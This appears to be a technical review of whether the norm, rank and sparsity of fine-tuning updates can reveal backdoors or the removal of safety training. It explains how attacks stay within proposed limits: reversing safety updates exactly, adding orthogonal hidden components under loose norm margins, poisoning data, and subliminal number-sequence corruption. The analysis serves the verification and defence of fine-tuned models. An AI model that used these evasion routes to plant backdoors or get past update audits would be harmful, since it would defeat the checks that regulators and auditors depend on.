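# Norm, rank and sparsity of fine-tuning updates, and whether they separate benign from adversarial changes

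## Weight updates and how their size, rank and sparsity are measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network already trained for general use. A company might fine-tune a language model on several thousand of its own customer letters so that it writes in the house style. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine which output the network computes from a given input. The update is each weight's new value minus its old value, so anyone who has both sets of weights can calculate it.

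Whoever fine-tunes a model can also add behaviour that nobody asked for, or undo the earlier training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, and then hand it over as an ordinary fine-tune. Testing the model may not reveal this, because the added behaviour may appear only on inputs a tester would not think to try. An alternative is to inspect the weight update. Shang and Chen (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* that benign updates tend to be small relative to the base weights, to have low effective rank, and to be sparse where the training used adapters. Hostile changes, they argue, typically need updates that are larger, higher in rank or denser. Most of these terms can be defined in several ways, and the claim can be true under one definition and false under another.

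### What fine-tuning changes

Most weights of a language model sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. A layer of the network receives a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by its weight matrix $W$ and passes on the list $Wx$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how strongly the $j$-th input feeds the $i$-th output. These tables can be very large. In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a single matrix can have 12,288 rows and as many columns, which makes about 151 million entries. Write $W_0$ for a matrix before fine-tuning and $W^*$ for the same matrix afterwards. The update is

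$$\Delta W = W^* - W_0 .$$

In full fine-tuning every weight may change, so the update contains as many numbers as the model itself. Storing a separate set of that size for every task is expensive, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes $W_0$, which has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and trains two thin matrices instead: $B$, with $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Their product, scaled by a constant, is the update:

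$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA .$$

$B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. With $r = 4$ on one of GPT-3's square matrices, LoRA trains about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. It still generally changes almost every weight in the matrix, because the product $BA$ has hardly any zeros. The user can also add this product to $W_0$ and ship one ordinary matrix. The trace of LoRA left in the weights is then the limited rank of the update.

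Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small new layers, called adapters, between the existing parts of the network. An adapter shrinks a list of $d$ numbers to $m$ numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to $d$ numbers and adds it to the input. This takes $2md + d + m$ parameters, or 101,050 when $d$ is 1,000 and $m$ is 50. The original matrices stay fixed, but they also trained new layer-normalisation parameters for each task (a small set that rescales the numbers passing between layers).

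Prefix tuning leaves all the original weights unchanged. In the version introduced by Li and Liang in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), the user trains a short series of vectors, and the model attends to them as if they were extra words in front of the text. These vectors came to about 0.1% of the parameters. At every layer, they join the keys and values, the two sequences from which the attention mechanism draws information about other words (*Improving generalization in large language models by learning prefix subspaces*, 2023).

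Adapter layers and prefix tuning leave the base matrices unchanged and put nearly all of the change in parameters that the base model does not have, so comparing only the original matrices would reveal nothing. Shang and Chen class prefix tuning as a sparse update, which is reasonable if one treats the new parameters as entries that used to be zero. Methods that train a chosen subset of the existing weights are more clearly sparse. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, call these methods selection-based. One of their examples is BitFit, which trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix.

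*Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library of that name, uses "adapter" for a broad family of modular methods that train few parameters, which includes LoRA. A claim that adapters give sparse updates can therefore be true of BitFit but false of LoRA.

### Size

The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, which treats the matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the length of that list:

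$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2} .$$

On its own this number means little, since a norm of 5 would be enormous for one matrix and negligible for another. Dividing by the norm of the base weights gives the relative norm,

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F} ,$$

so that 0.01 stands for an update one hundredth the size of the matrix it changes.

The other common measure, and every measure of rank, rests on the singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

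$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the direction $v_i$, stretches it by the factor $\sigma_i$ and sends it out along the direction $u_i$. The directions all have length one, and the $v_i$ are at right angles to each other, as are the $u_i$. The factors $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, and the largest of them is the spectral norm:

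$$\|\Delta W\|_2 = \max_{\|x\|=1} \|\Delta W x\| = \sigma_1 .$$

The spectral norm is the most the matrix can stretch any input, while the Frobenius norm combines the stretching in all directions. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm and can be larger by a factor of up to the square root of the rank, which is 64 for a full-rank matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. One of Shang and Chen's example rules for fine-tuning caps the Frobenius norm, but their formal definition of a norm-bounded update caps the spectral norm. The same numerical cap allows far more total change when it applies to the spectral norm.

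The relative norm of an update also depends on whether it is computed for one matrix or for the whole model. Suppose a model has 100 matrices of equal norm, and fine-tuning changes only one of them, by a relative norm of 0.5. The relative norm over the whole model is then 0.05, so reporting only this figure would hide the large change to that matrix.

### Four measures of rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which is the number of independent directions in which it has any effect. A LoRA update has rank at most $r$ by construction. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) point out in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny perturbation can change the exact rank, because a singular value of one billionth counts as much as a singular value of one thousand. Rounding is a common source of such perturbations. If someone merges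 a rank-four LoRA update into the base weights, saves the result in a low-precision format and later subtracts the base weights, rounding errors can give the recovered update full rank. Numerical software therefore ignores singular values below a small cut-off, so the computed rank depends on the cut-off.

Stable rank avoids the problem by weighing directions according to their strength:

$$\operatorname{sr}(\Delta W) = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} .$$

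It lies between 1 and the exact rank, and it stays close to 1 whenever one direction dominates.

A third approach counts how many of the leading directions together hold 90% of the squared Frobenius norm. This is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; 0.9 \sum_i \sigma_i^2 .$$

Cutting off the decomposition after $k$ pieces gives the best possible approximation of rank $k$, a known result restated in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022). The count is therefore the lowest rank at which an approximation of the update loses no more than a tenth of its squared norm. The 90% threshold is a convention, and a threshold of 95% or 99% gives a higher count for the same matrix.

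The last measure comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly, and they built it from entropy, which measures how evenly a total is spread over its parts. One divides each singular value by the sum of them all, takes the entropy of the resulting shares and raises $e$ to that power:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \operatorname{erank}(\Delta W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) .$$

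If $n$ directions have equal shares, the answer is exactly $n$. If one direction has nearly everything, the answer is just above 1.

An update with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has an exact rank of 4. The squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 12, so the stable rank is 12/9, or about 1.33. The 90% count is 3, because 90% of 12 is 10.8, and the two largest squares add up to 10 while the three largest add up to 11. For the entropy measure, the singular values' shares of their sum are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Their entropy is about 1.24, and $e^{1.24}$ is about 3.46. The "effective rank" of this matrix could therefore be reported as about 1.33 or about 3.46, depending on which formula an author uses.

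The table compares this update with two others. One has only two singular values, which are equal. The other, based on an example from Ipsen and Saibaba, has 1,000 singular values, each half as large as the one before.

| Singular values | Exact rank | Stable rank | Directions for 90% | Entropy-based effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 3.46 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
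| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … (1,000 values) | 1,000 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.00 |

The choice of measure affects the order of the updates as well as their values. The first update is lower than the second by stable rank but higher by the other three measures. An experimenter comparing hostile updates with ordinary ones could therefore report from the same data that the hostile ones have higher or lower rank, depending on the measure. Thibeault and colleagues show that, for any single update, stable rank never exceeds the entropy-based measure, which never exceeds exact rank. The 90% count has no fixed place in this order. For 1,000 equal singular values it is 900, while every other measure in the table gives 1,000.

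The name "effective rank" can refer to different measures. Ipsen and Saibaba note that it is also used for stable rank, and some authors compute the entropy-based version from the squared singular values, which for singular values 3, 1, 1, 1 gives 2.31 instead of 3.46. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes families of such indices, which all equal the true rank when the non-zero singular values are equal and otherwise differ in how much weight they give to the small ones.

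Real updates show the same divergence. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, trained LoRA on two sizes of the language model RoBERTa and found that the update's stable rank stayed within a narrow range as they raised $r$ from 1 to the full width of the layer. Shang and Chen write that benign updates have low effective rank, but they give no formula for it, and their system limits exact rank. An update can therefore fit their description and still exceed the limit, as the update in the third row of the table would for any limit below 1,000.

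### Sparsity, and how the three properties come apart

An update is sparse if few of its entries are non-zero. The usual notation for the count is

$$\|\Delta W\|_0 = \#\{(i,j) : \Delta W_{ij} \neq 0\} ,$$

and dividing by the number of entries gives the fraction of weights that changed. Like exact rank, this count ignores magnitude, so a weight that moved by a millionth counts as fully as one that doubled.

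Norm, rank and sparsity can vary separately. Three updates to a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can each have a Frobenius norm of 1 but differ in rank or sparsity. The first changes a single entry by 1, so it is as sparse as an update can be and has rank one. The second adds about 0.032 to each diagonal entry. It changes only one weight in a thousand, but its rank is 1,000, the maximum. The third adds 0.001 to every entry, but its rank is one because all its rows are identical. It is an outer product, a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which is what LoRA produces at $r = 1$. Multiplying any of the three updates by 1,000 makes its norm 1,000 times larger without changing its rank or sparsity.

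A bound on one of these quantities therefore does not bound the others, except that a matrix with at most $k$ non-zero entries has rank at most $k$. This exception is of little use for a large matrix, where changing one weight in a thousand can be enough for full rank, as the diagonal update shows. Allowing only four weights to change keeps the rank at or below four, but does not limit the size of those changes. Every weight in the matrix can still change when the rank is limited to four. Why ordinary training should keep any of these quantities low is a separate, empirical question, which involves small learning rates and the fine-tuning method.

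### Benign and adversarial updates

A benign update is trained only for its declared purpose. An adversarial update is intended to add undeclared behaviour or to undo safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The standard example of undeclared behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a coding assistant might normally write sound code but insert a security flaw when the request contains a certain odd phrase.

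Attackers commonly install backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, meaning examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers doing this with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, both of which honest users also use. LoRA at $r = 4$ produces an update of rank at most four, whether the user is honest or an attacker.

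Shang and Chen list another aim for the adversary, making larger changes than the agreed limits allow. Guarding against this makes sense in a contract, but this aim doesn't belong in a test of whether size reveals intent, because a size limit will by definition catch any update that counts as adversarial for being too large.

"Benign" and "adversarial" describe the purpose of an update, not its outcome. A firm that fine-tunes a model on harmless letters has made a benign update even if the model then refuses fewer dangerous requests, and an attacker's update is still adversarial if its backdoor never fires. Two people with different intentions could in principle produce identical update matrices, so measurements of an update can at best detect differences that tend to accompany intent.

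How well they do so is a statistical question, and the usual yardstick is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each update a score $s$, which might simply be its relative norm. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial update scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{adv}} > s_{\text{ben}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{adv}} = s_{\text{ben}}) .$$

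Suppose two benign updates have relative norms of 0.01 and 0.03, and two adversarial ones have 0.02 and 0.05. The adversarial update has the larger norm in three of the four possible benign-adversarial pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A value well below 0.5 means that adversarial updates tend to score lower, which is also useful if the person using the detector knows beforehand that lower scores point to adversarial updates.

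An AUROC depends on the collection of updates used to measure it. If every benign update came from LoRA and every adversarial one from full fine-tuning, a detector based on exact rank could reach an AUROC of 1 by separating the two training methods. AUROC also does not provide a threshold for rejecting updates, which must be calibrated on updates already known to be benign.

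## Four views of what these measurements can show

In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, Shang and Chen justified limiting an update by arguing that honest updates have a recognisable structure, which hostile ones tend to break. The revised version, *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026), presents the same limits as rules that a fine-tuner must keep, whatever the motive for breaking them. Other researchers argue that hostile training is ordinary training on different data, so its updates have no distinctive size or rank. A fourth view is that an update's direction provides information that its size does not.

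### Honest and hostile updates differ in structure

Shang and Chen expect benign updates to be small, low-rank and, with adapters, sparse. They attribute the low rank to the low-dimensional structure of gradients. They write that adding a backdoor or removing safety training typically takes coordinated changes across several layers or large changes to specific subspaces of the weights.

The argument for this is plausible. A model that already writes good English needs only a small change to write in a company's house style. An attacker who removes safety training has to reverse something the developer deliberately added, and one who adds a backdoor has to tie an arbitrary phrase to an arbitrary response without changing the model's other responses. Both tasks look harder than learning a house style, so one might expect them to need a bigger or more complicated change.

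The claim can be useful even if some attacks go unnoticed. Shang and Chen say an attacker must either stay within the limits that honest updates normally meet, which makes the attack much less effective, or exceed them and risk detection. They accept that an attacker who stays within the limits could still do some harm, and they recommend testing the model's behaviour as well.

Their description of hostile changes only partly matches the proposed limits. A large change to a small subspace has low rank, so it could exceed a limit on the norm but would stay within a limit on rank. Limits that apply to one matrix at a time cannot detect coordination across layers. If 32 matrices each change by exactly the permitted norm, all of them pass, although the norm of the whole update is about 5.7 times the limit for one matrix. Honest users also change many layers at once, whether they use LoRA or full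 fine-tuning.

Shang and Chen cite two works for the hostile half of their claim. For the benign half they mention "empirical studies" but cite none.

In one of the two, *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained small language models to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 positive film reviews, 5% of the positive examples, and left the labels correct. The resulting model called 99% of negative reviews positive when they ended with the phrase, compared with 10% for a model fine-tuned without the poison. When they also flipped the labels, 20 poisoned examples were enough for a 100% success rate on four sets of reviews. Their main text reports attack success, accuracy and word frequencies, but not the norm, rank or density of any update. The small number of poisoned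 examples gives little reason to think that a backdoor needs an unusually large change.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) do examine weight updates, but ones that add safety training. They fine-tuned a small model on synthetic data to refuse unsafe requests, and ran similar analyses on Llama models. They used a version of effective rank, the number of directions that hold 99% of the squared norm, to choose which directions of the update to examine. Their main text does not compare the size, rank or density of benign and adversarial updates.

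Their results are awkward for the claim that removing safety takes a large change. They describe safety fine-tuning as changing the weights only minimally. If $\Delta W$ is the update that added the safety training, then $-\Delta W$ removes it exactly:

$$(W + \Delta W) - \Delta W = W .$$

The safety-training update and its reversal have the same norm, the same singular values and the same number of non-zero entries. Any limit on these measures that allows the safety training would therefore also allow its reversal. An attacker who has only the safe model cannot calculate the reversal and would have to approximate it by training, which might take a larger change, although the task itself does not require one.

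Shang and Chen also cite *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024), which studies a backdoor that is already in the weights when an honest user receives them. The paper examines whether the backdoor survives when the user fine-tunes a few parameters on clean data, and it describes a defence that tries to recognise inputs containing the trigger. The user's update is benign in this case, and the backdoor is in the base weights, which would be subtracted to isolate the update. The paper therefore doesn't show what an adversarial update looks like.

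Shang and Chen list backdoors aimed at particular attention heads among their test cases, but they report detection results only for updates that exceed a stated norm, rank or number of changed weights.

### How to set the limits

To set a limit on the norm, Shang and Chen recommend running the intended fine-tuning several times on representative data and measuring the Frobenius norm of the update to each block of weights. They suggest a limit of two to three times the measured norm, to allow for variation between benign runs. For training with weight decay, they say one can also estimate the expected norm from the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the dataset.

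This margin leaves an attacker a lot of room. Suppose the benign part of an update has a norm of 1 and the attacker adds a hidden part at right angles to it, with norm $h$. The total norm is $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$. A limit of 2 allows a hidden part of norm 1.73, and a limit of 3 allows one of 2.83, nearly three times the norm of the benign part. A tighter limit leaves less room but rejects more benign updates. In their later test on GPT-2, Shang and colleagues set the limit at 3.0, just above the largest norm they measured, 2.9. Under the earlier advice, the limit would have been between 5.8 and 8.7.

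The advice on rank depends on whether the verifier, the person checking the update, knows how the fine-tuner trained. If the method is LoRA with a known rank, the limit should equal or slightly exceed that rank. If the method is unknown, Shang and Chen suggest a limit of twice the training rank. This seems hard to apply, since a verifier who doesn't know the method may not know the training rank either, and full fine-tuning has none. Doubling also leaves room for a second update of the same rank. The sum of a benign rank-8 update and an adversarial rank-8 update has rank at most 16, so it would pass.

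For sparsity, they set the limit at the number of weights that the method should change. With prefix tuning, this is the number of prefix vectors multiplied by their length. With adapter-based methods, it is the number of parameters in the modules being adapted, plus a small margin for numerical effects. That is much larger than the number of parameters in the adapter. For example, LoRA with $r = 8$ trains 65,536 parameters for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries. A limit of 16.8 million has no effect for that matrix, because it lets every entry change. But a limit of 65,536 would reject almost any honest LoRA update, because LoRA changes nearly every entry.

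Shang and Chen also say the limits should exclude clearly adversarial changes, but the procedure they describe measures only benign updates. Adversarial updates can be expected to fall outside the resulting limits only if the separation claim is true.

### Norm limits in federated learning

Researchers had already used the norm against hostile updates in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own data, and the server averages the updates they send back. With 100 participants, each update counts for one hundredth of the average, so an attacker may multiply a hostile update by 100 to compensate, which gives it a suspiciously large norm.

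Sun, Kairouz and colleagues studied this defence in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). The server can reject updates whose norm exceeds a limit $M$, or it can clip them, which means shrinking them until they meet it:

$$\Delta W_{\text{clipped}} = \frac{\Delta W}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta W\|_F / M)} .$$

If the attacker's original update had a norm of 1, the multiplied version has a norm of 100. Clipping the norm to $M = 2$ cuts the update's contribution to the average from 1 to 0.02. Later work found harmful updates whose norms stay within the bound.

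The case for a norm limit is stronger here than in ordinary fine-tuning, because averaging shrinks the attacker's update and so gives the attacker a reason to enlarge it. Someone who fine-tunes a model alone and then releases it has no such reason, since the hostile update reaches the user at its original size.

### A limit is a rule to enforce

The revised paper omits the separation claim from both the main text and the appendices that prove soundness and zero-knowledge. Shang and colleagues now write that their system enforces a policy chosen by the verifier and does not infer intent. The verifier might be a regulator, an auditor or a platform operator. If a fine-tuner declares a rank-8 LoRA update, for example, the verifier checks the update's rank and rejects any update whose rank exceeds 8. The revision still cites both works that the earlier version cited for its claim about adversarial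 updates, but only as examples of attacks a fine-tuner could attempt.

This position is attractive because it needs no theory of what attackers do. Suppose a hospital allows a supplier to adapt a model with rank-8 LoRA, and the supplier returns an update of rank 40. The hospital can refuse the update without knowing whether the supplier made a mistake, did an extra round of training or added a backdoor, because the update breaks the agreement in every case. An honest supplier also knows the limit beforehand and can choose a training method that meets it, whereas a detector of bad intent might flag an honest supplier merely for having unusual data.

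Honest fine-tuning still has to be able to meet the limits. Shang and colleagues justify them by pointing out that regularisation keeps the norm down, LoRA limits the rank, and prompt-based tuning gives sparse updates. LoRA limits the rank by construction, so they don't need the more general claim that fine-tuning tends to produce low-rank updates. But a limit chosen for LoRA would be little use to a company that wants full fine-tuning.

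They are also explicit that an update can satisfy the policy and still be harmful. A limit $\varepsilon$ on the norm does bound how far the outputs can move, provided that the outputs change at a limited rate $L$ as the weights change:

$$\|f(x; W^*) - f(x; W_0)\| \le L\varepsilon .$$

Here $f(x; W)$ is the output for input $x$ with weights $W$. Shang and colleagues note that this bound can be much larger than the actual change. If $L\varepsilon$ is large enough to allow both a refusal and a dangerous answer, the guarantee does not determine which one the model will give. They therefore recommend combining tests of behaviour with their checks, which use cryptographic proofs so that the weights can stay private.

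### Hostile training is ordinary training

An attacker who poisons a dataset can leave the rest of the training process unchanged. At every step, the optimiser calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the weights a short distance the other way. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the update after $T$ steps is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t ,$$

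where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. Many training programs also shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds some maximum $c$. The norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the norms, so

$$\|\Delta W\|_F \le \eta\, T\, c .$$

With a learning rate of 0.0001, 1,000 steps and $c = 1$, the update's norm cannot exceed 0.1, whether the training data is customer letters or instructions to build a weapon. The cap on a LoRA update's rank doesn't depend on the data either. An attacker who copies an honest user's settings therefore gets the same limits on norm and rank.

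Two updates with the same ceiling can still differ in size. Gradients from harmful examples might keep pointing the same way and add up, while those from varied benign examples partly cancel, which would make the harmful update larger. The argument from a shared ceiling is most convincing when the poison is a small part of the data, as in Raghuram and colleagues' experiments, because nearly all the examples are then ones an honest user would have used.

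Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, went further and used training data with no visible harmful content. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users' false statements, and had it generate random number sequences. They then fine-tuned a well-behaved copy on those numbers. After about 250 sequences, its sycophancy rate was around 94%, up more than 50 percentage points. For comparison, they trained other copies on numbers from the original GPT-2, and these copies stayed close to the original in general performance.

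In both cases the student model learns from lists of numbers, so an inspector would see little difference between the two training runs. Vir and Bhatnagar conclude that the corruption "mimics the model's natural fine-tuning process" and is therefore hard to detect. This claim is less precise than saying the updates have the same norm or rank, and it is based on a small model.

The argument also applies only to attackers who train the model. Someone who edits weights directly is not limited by a learning rate or a number of steps, and could produce a change that looks nothing like fine-tuning. But an attacker who wanted to avoid notice could use ordinary training instead.

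### Direction instead of size

Adding safety training and exactly reversing it give the same norm, rank and sparsity, but the two updates point in opposite directions. The usual way to compare directions is to multiply the matching entries of two updates, add up the products and divide by both norms:

$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_1)_{ij} (\Delta W_2)_{ij}}{\|\Delta W_1\|_F\, \|\Delta W_2\|_F} .$$

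The result is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates that point in opposite directions. Doubling either update doesn't change the result.

One view is that the training examples should determine an update's direction, even if the optimiser determines much of its size and rank. Training a model to answer a dangerous question and training it to refuse raise the probability of different responses, so the gradients should differ even when the question, learning rate and number of steps are identical. Over many examples, these differences could add up enough to measure.

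In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), Bao, Zhang and colleagues make this case for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. They train reference models from the same base, some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them and some to do harmless tasks. They average the updates within each group, then combine the refusal and harmless averages into one non-harmful reference. For an unknown update, they find the mixture of the harmful and non-harmful references that fits it best, and use the harmful share of that mixture as a score. Doubling the unknown update doubles both parts of the mixture, so the harmful share stays practically the same.

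Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models to check whether their score reflects what a model learned to do. Both models in a pair saw the same prompts in the same order, with the same random seed. Only the answers to the harmful prompts differed, so that one model learned to comply and the other to refuse. They report that their score separates such pairs better than the norm does.

The method's reliance on references is also its main drawback. Bao and colleagues build a new set for each base model, and they look for compliance with harmful requests. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant insert security flaws might move the weights in quite a different direction, and a verifier who hasn't thought of that attack won't have trained a reference for it.

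Comparing an update with the base weights requires no such references. Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning mostly changes weights along output directions that the original matrix hardly uses, much more than ordinary instruction training does. This is again a difference in direction, so two updates of equal norm and rank could differ in this way. But the finding concerns training that adds safety, and a backdoor may not show the same pattern.

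### Where the views part

The separation claim holds only if benign updates are small, low in rank or sparse across the methods and tasks that honest users choose. Enforcement requires only that a user who declares a limit can keep to it. But even a strong regularity in benign updates would not show that hostile updates differ. If updates have low rank because gradients have a low-dimensional structure, as Shang and Chen suggest, then an attacker's updates should tend to have low rank too, since the attacker also trains with gradients. A regularity can separate the two only if its cause is absent from hostile training.

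The views also differ on how much harm an update can do within the limits. Shang and Chen expect an attack kept within them to lose much of its effect. Anyone who thinks hostile training is ordinary training expects it to lose little, because the attacker's update would have been within the limits anyway. One could settle this by setting a limit that benign updates meet, then measuring how well backdoors and safety removal work under it.

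A threshold on the norm is hard to set in practice because the norm depends on how long and how fast someone trains. A limit calibrated on runs of 500 steps might reject a benign run of 10,000 steps, while a limit loose enough for the longer run might let a short adversarial one through. The norm could therefore separate benign from adversarial updates well within one training set-up, even if no single threshold works across several. Comparing the directions of updates removes the dependence on size, but references made with one dataset or training method may not work for another.

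These answers determine what a limit on updates is useful for. If adversarial updates usually exceed what benign fine-tuning requires, a breach of the limit is evidence of an attack. If they don't, a breach is still evidence that the fine-tuner departed from what was agreed. A regulator could act on that, but would need a different test to find a backdoor in an update that stayed within the limit.

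## How large the change is in ordinary fine-tuning

Most people fine-tune language models with the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. In plain gradient descent a larger gradient produces a larger step, but Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so the learning rate largely determines how far each weight moves. We can therefore estimate the norm of an update from the training settings alone.

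### How far Adam moves a weight

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. At step $t$ it changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is the same number $g$ at every step, then $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so the weight moves by almost exactly $\eta$ each step. Multiplying every gradient by 100 barely changes the step. If the gradients keep changing sign, they partly cancel in $\hat m$ and the step is shorter than $\eta$.

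A step can also be longer than $\eta$ when the gradient grows suddenly after a run of small gradients, because $v$ usually averages over more steps than $m$ and so reacts more slowly. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) derives an upper limit of about $1.41\,\eta$ for a setting common in large training runs, and $10\,\eta$ for the PyTorch default. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) proves a looser limit, about $73\,\eta$ at the PyTorch settings, and notes that it does not depend on the network's width. Neither limit depends on what the training data contains.

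The total distance moved is at most the sum of the longest possible steps. For example, *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) calculates that eight trained parameters can move a combined distance of at most 28.75 times the learning rate in ten Adam steps. For learning rates of 0.001 to 0.008, that limit is 0.029 to 0.230.

### A worked example

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of 0.02 × 4,096, or about 82. Suppose training runs for 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00001, without weight decay, and each step moves every weight by exactly the learning rate. The following figures are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in a real run.

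If all the steps for a given weight have the same sign, the weight moves by 0.01. The update then has a norm of about 41, which is 50% of the norm of the base matrix. If the signs are random, most of the movement cancels and a typical weight ends up $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.00001$, or about 0.00032, from where it started. The norm is then about 1.3, or 1.6% of the base norm. For $T$ steps and base weights with standard deviation $s$, the relative norm is

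$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F} \approx \frac{\eta\,T}{s} \ \text{ (signs agree)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\eta\sqrt{T}}{s} \ \text{ (signs random)} .$$

The size of the matrix cancels out. Neither figure is a strict limit. A few of Adam's steps can be longer than the learning rate, which could push the norm above 50%. The norm can also fall below 1.6% if each step tends to undo the one before, as can happen when a weight is already near its best value. With random gradients, Adam's averaging has little net effect over a long run, because it makes individual steps shorter but neighbouring steps more alike.

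### Other settings that change the norm

Most runs lower the learning rate as they proceed. If it falls linearly to zero, the 50% in the example becomes 25%, and the 1.6% becomes about 0.9%.

The dataset affects the norm of the change mainly by determining the number of steps. With 32,000 examples and 32 examples per step, one pass through the data takes 1,000 steps. Using four times as much data, or making four passes instead of one, doubles the norm if the signs of the updates are random from step to step and quadruples it if they stay the same.

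Gradient clipping caps the total change in plain gradient descent, but it has much less effect under Adam. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged, so clipping matters only when it shrinks some gradients more than others. *AdvFD* (2026), which concerns image generation, derives a cap for AdamW from clipped gradients, but it divides the clipping threshold by $\epsilon$. With a threshold of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the cap for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 is one million, which is mathematically correct but too loose to be useful for a matrix whose norm is 82.

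Weight decay does not directly limit the size of the update, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their values before fine-tuning. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. In the worked example, a decay strength of 0.1 would shrink the matrix by about 0.1% over the run, which alone would produce an update with a norm of 0.08. If decay continued indefinitely with no gradient to oppose it, every weight would approach zero and the relative norm would approach 1. The cap in *AdvFD* therefore grows with the norm of the starting weights when weight decay is switched on. Shang and colleagues rely on regularisation to keep the norm of honest updates down, but only a penalty on the distance from the base weights does this directly.

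With LoRA, Adam limits the movement of the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and the update is their product multiplied by $\alpha/r$. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the update for the same $A$ and $B$. Adam doesn't take smaller steps to compensate, because it cancels most of the resulting change in the gradients. Suppose $r = 8$, $\alpha = 16$, the entries of $A$ have a standard deviation of 0.01, and $B$ trains for 1,000 steps with random signs at a learning rate of 0.0001. Ignoring the training of $A$, the update to the example matrix has a relative norm of about 0.9%. LoRA trains only 0.4% as many numbers as full fine-tuning here, but at this higher learning rate its update is more than half the 1.6% calculated for full fine-tuning.

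### Measurements on BERT and other early models

Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of BERT, an early language model with 109 million parameters. They fine-tuned it separately on eight language-understanding tasks, for 234 to 36,816 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. They reported the angle between the old and new weights on a scale where 0.5 is a right angle, the angle expected between two unrelated random matrices. The angles ranged from 0.001 to 0.027, or about 0.2 to 5 degrees. If the updates were roughly at right angles to the original weights, the angles imply relative norms of about 0.003 to 0.085.

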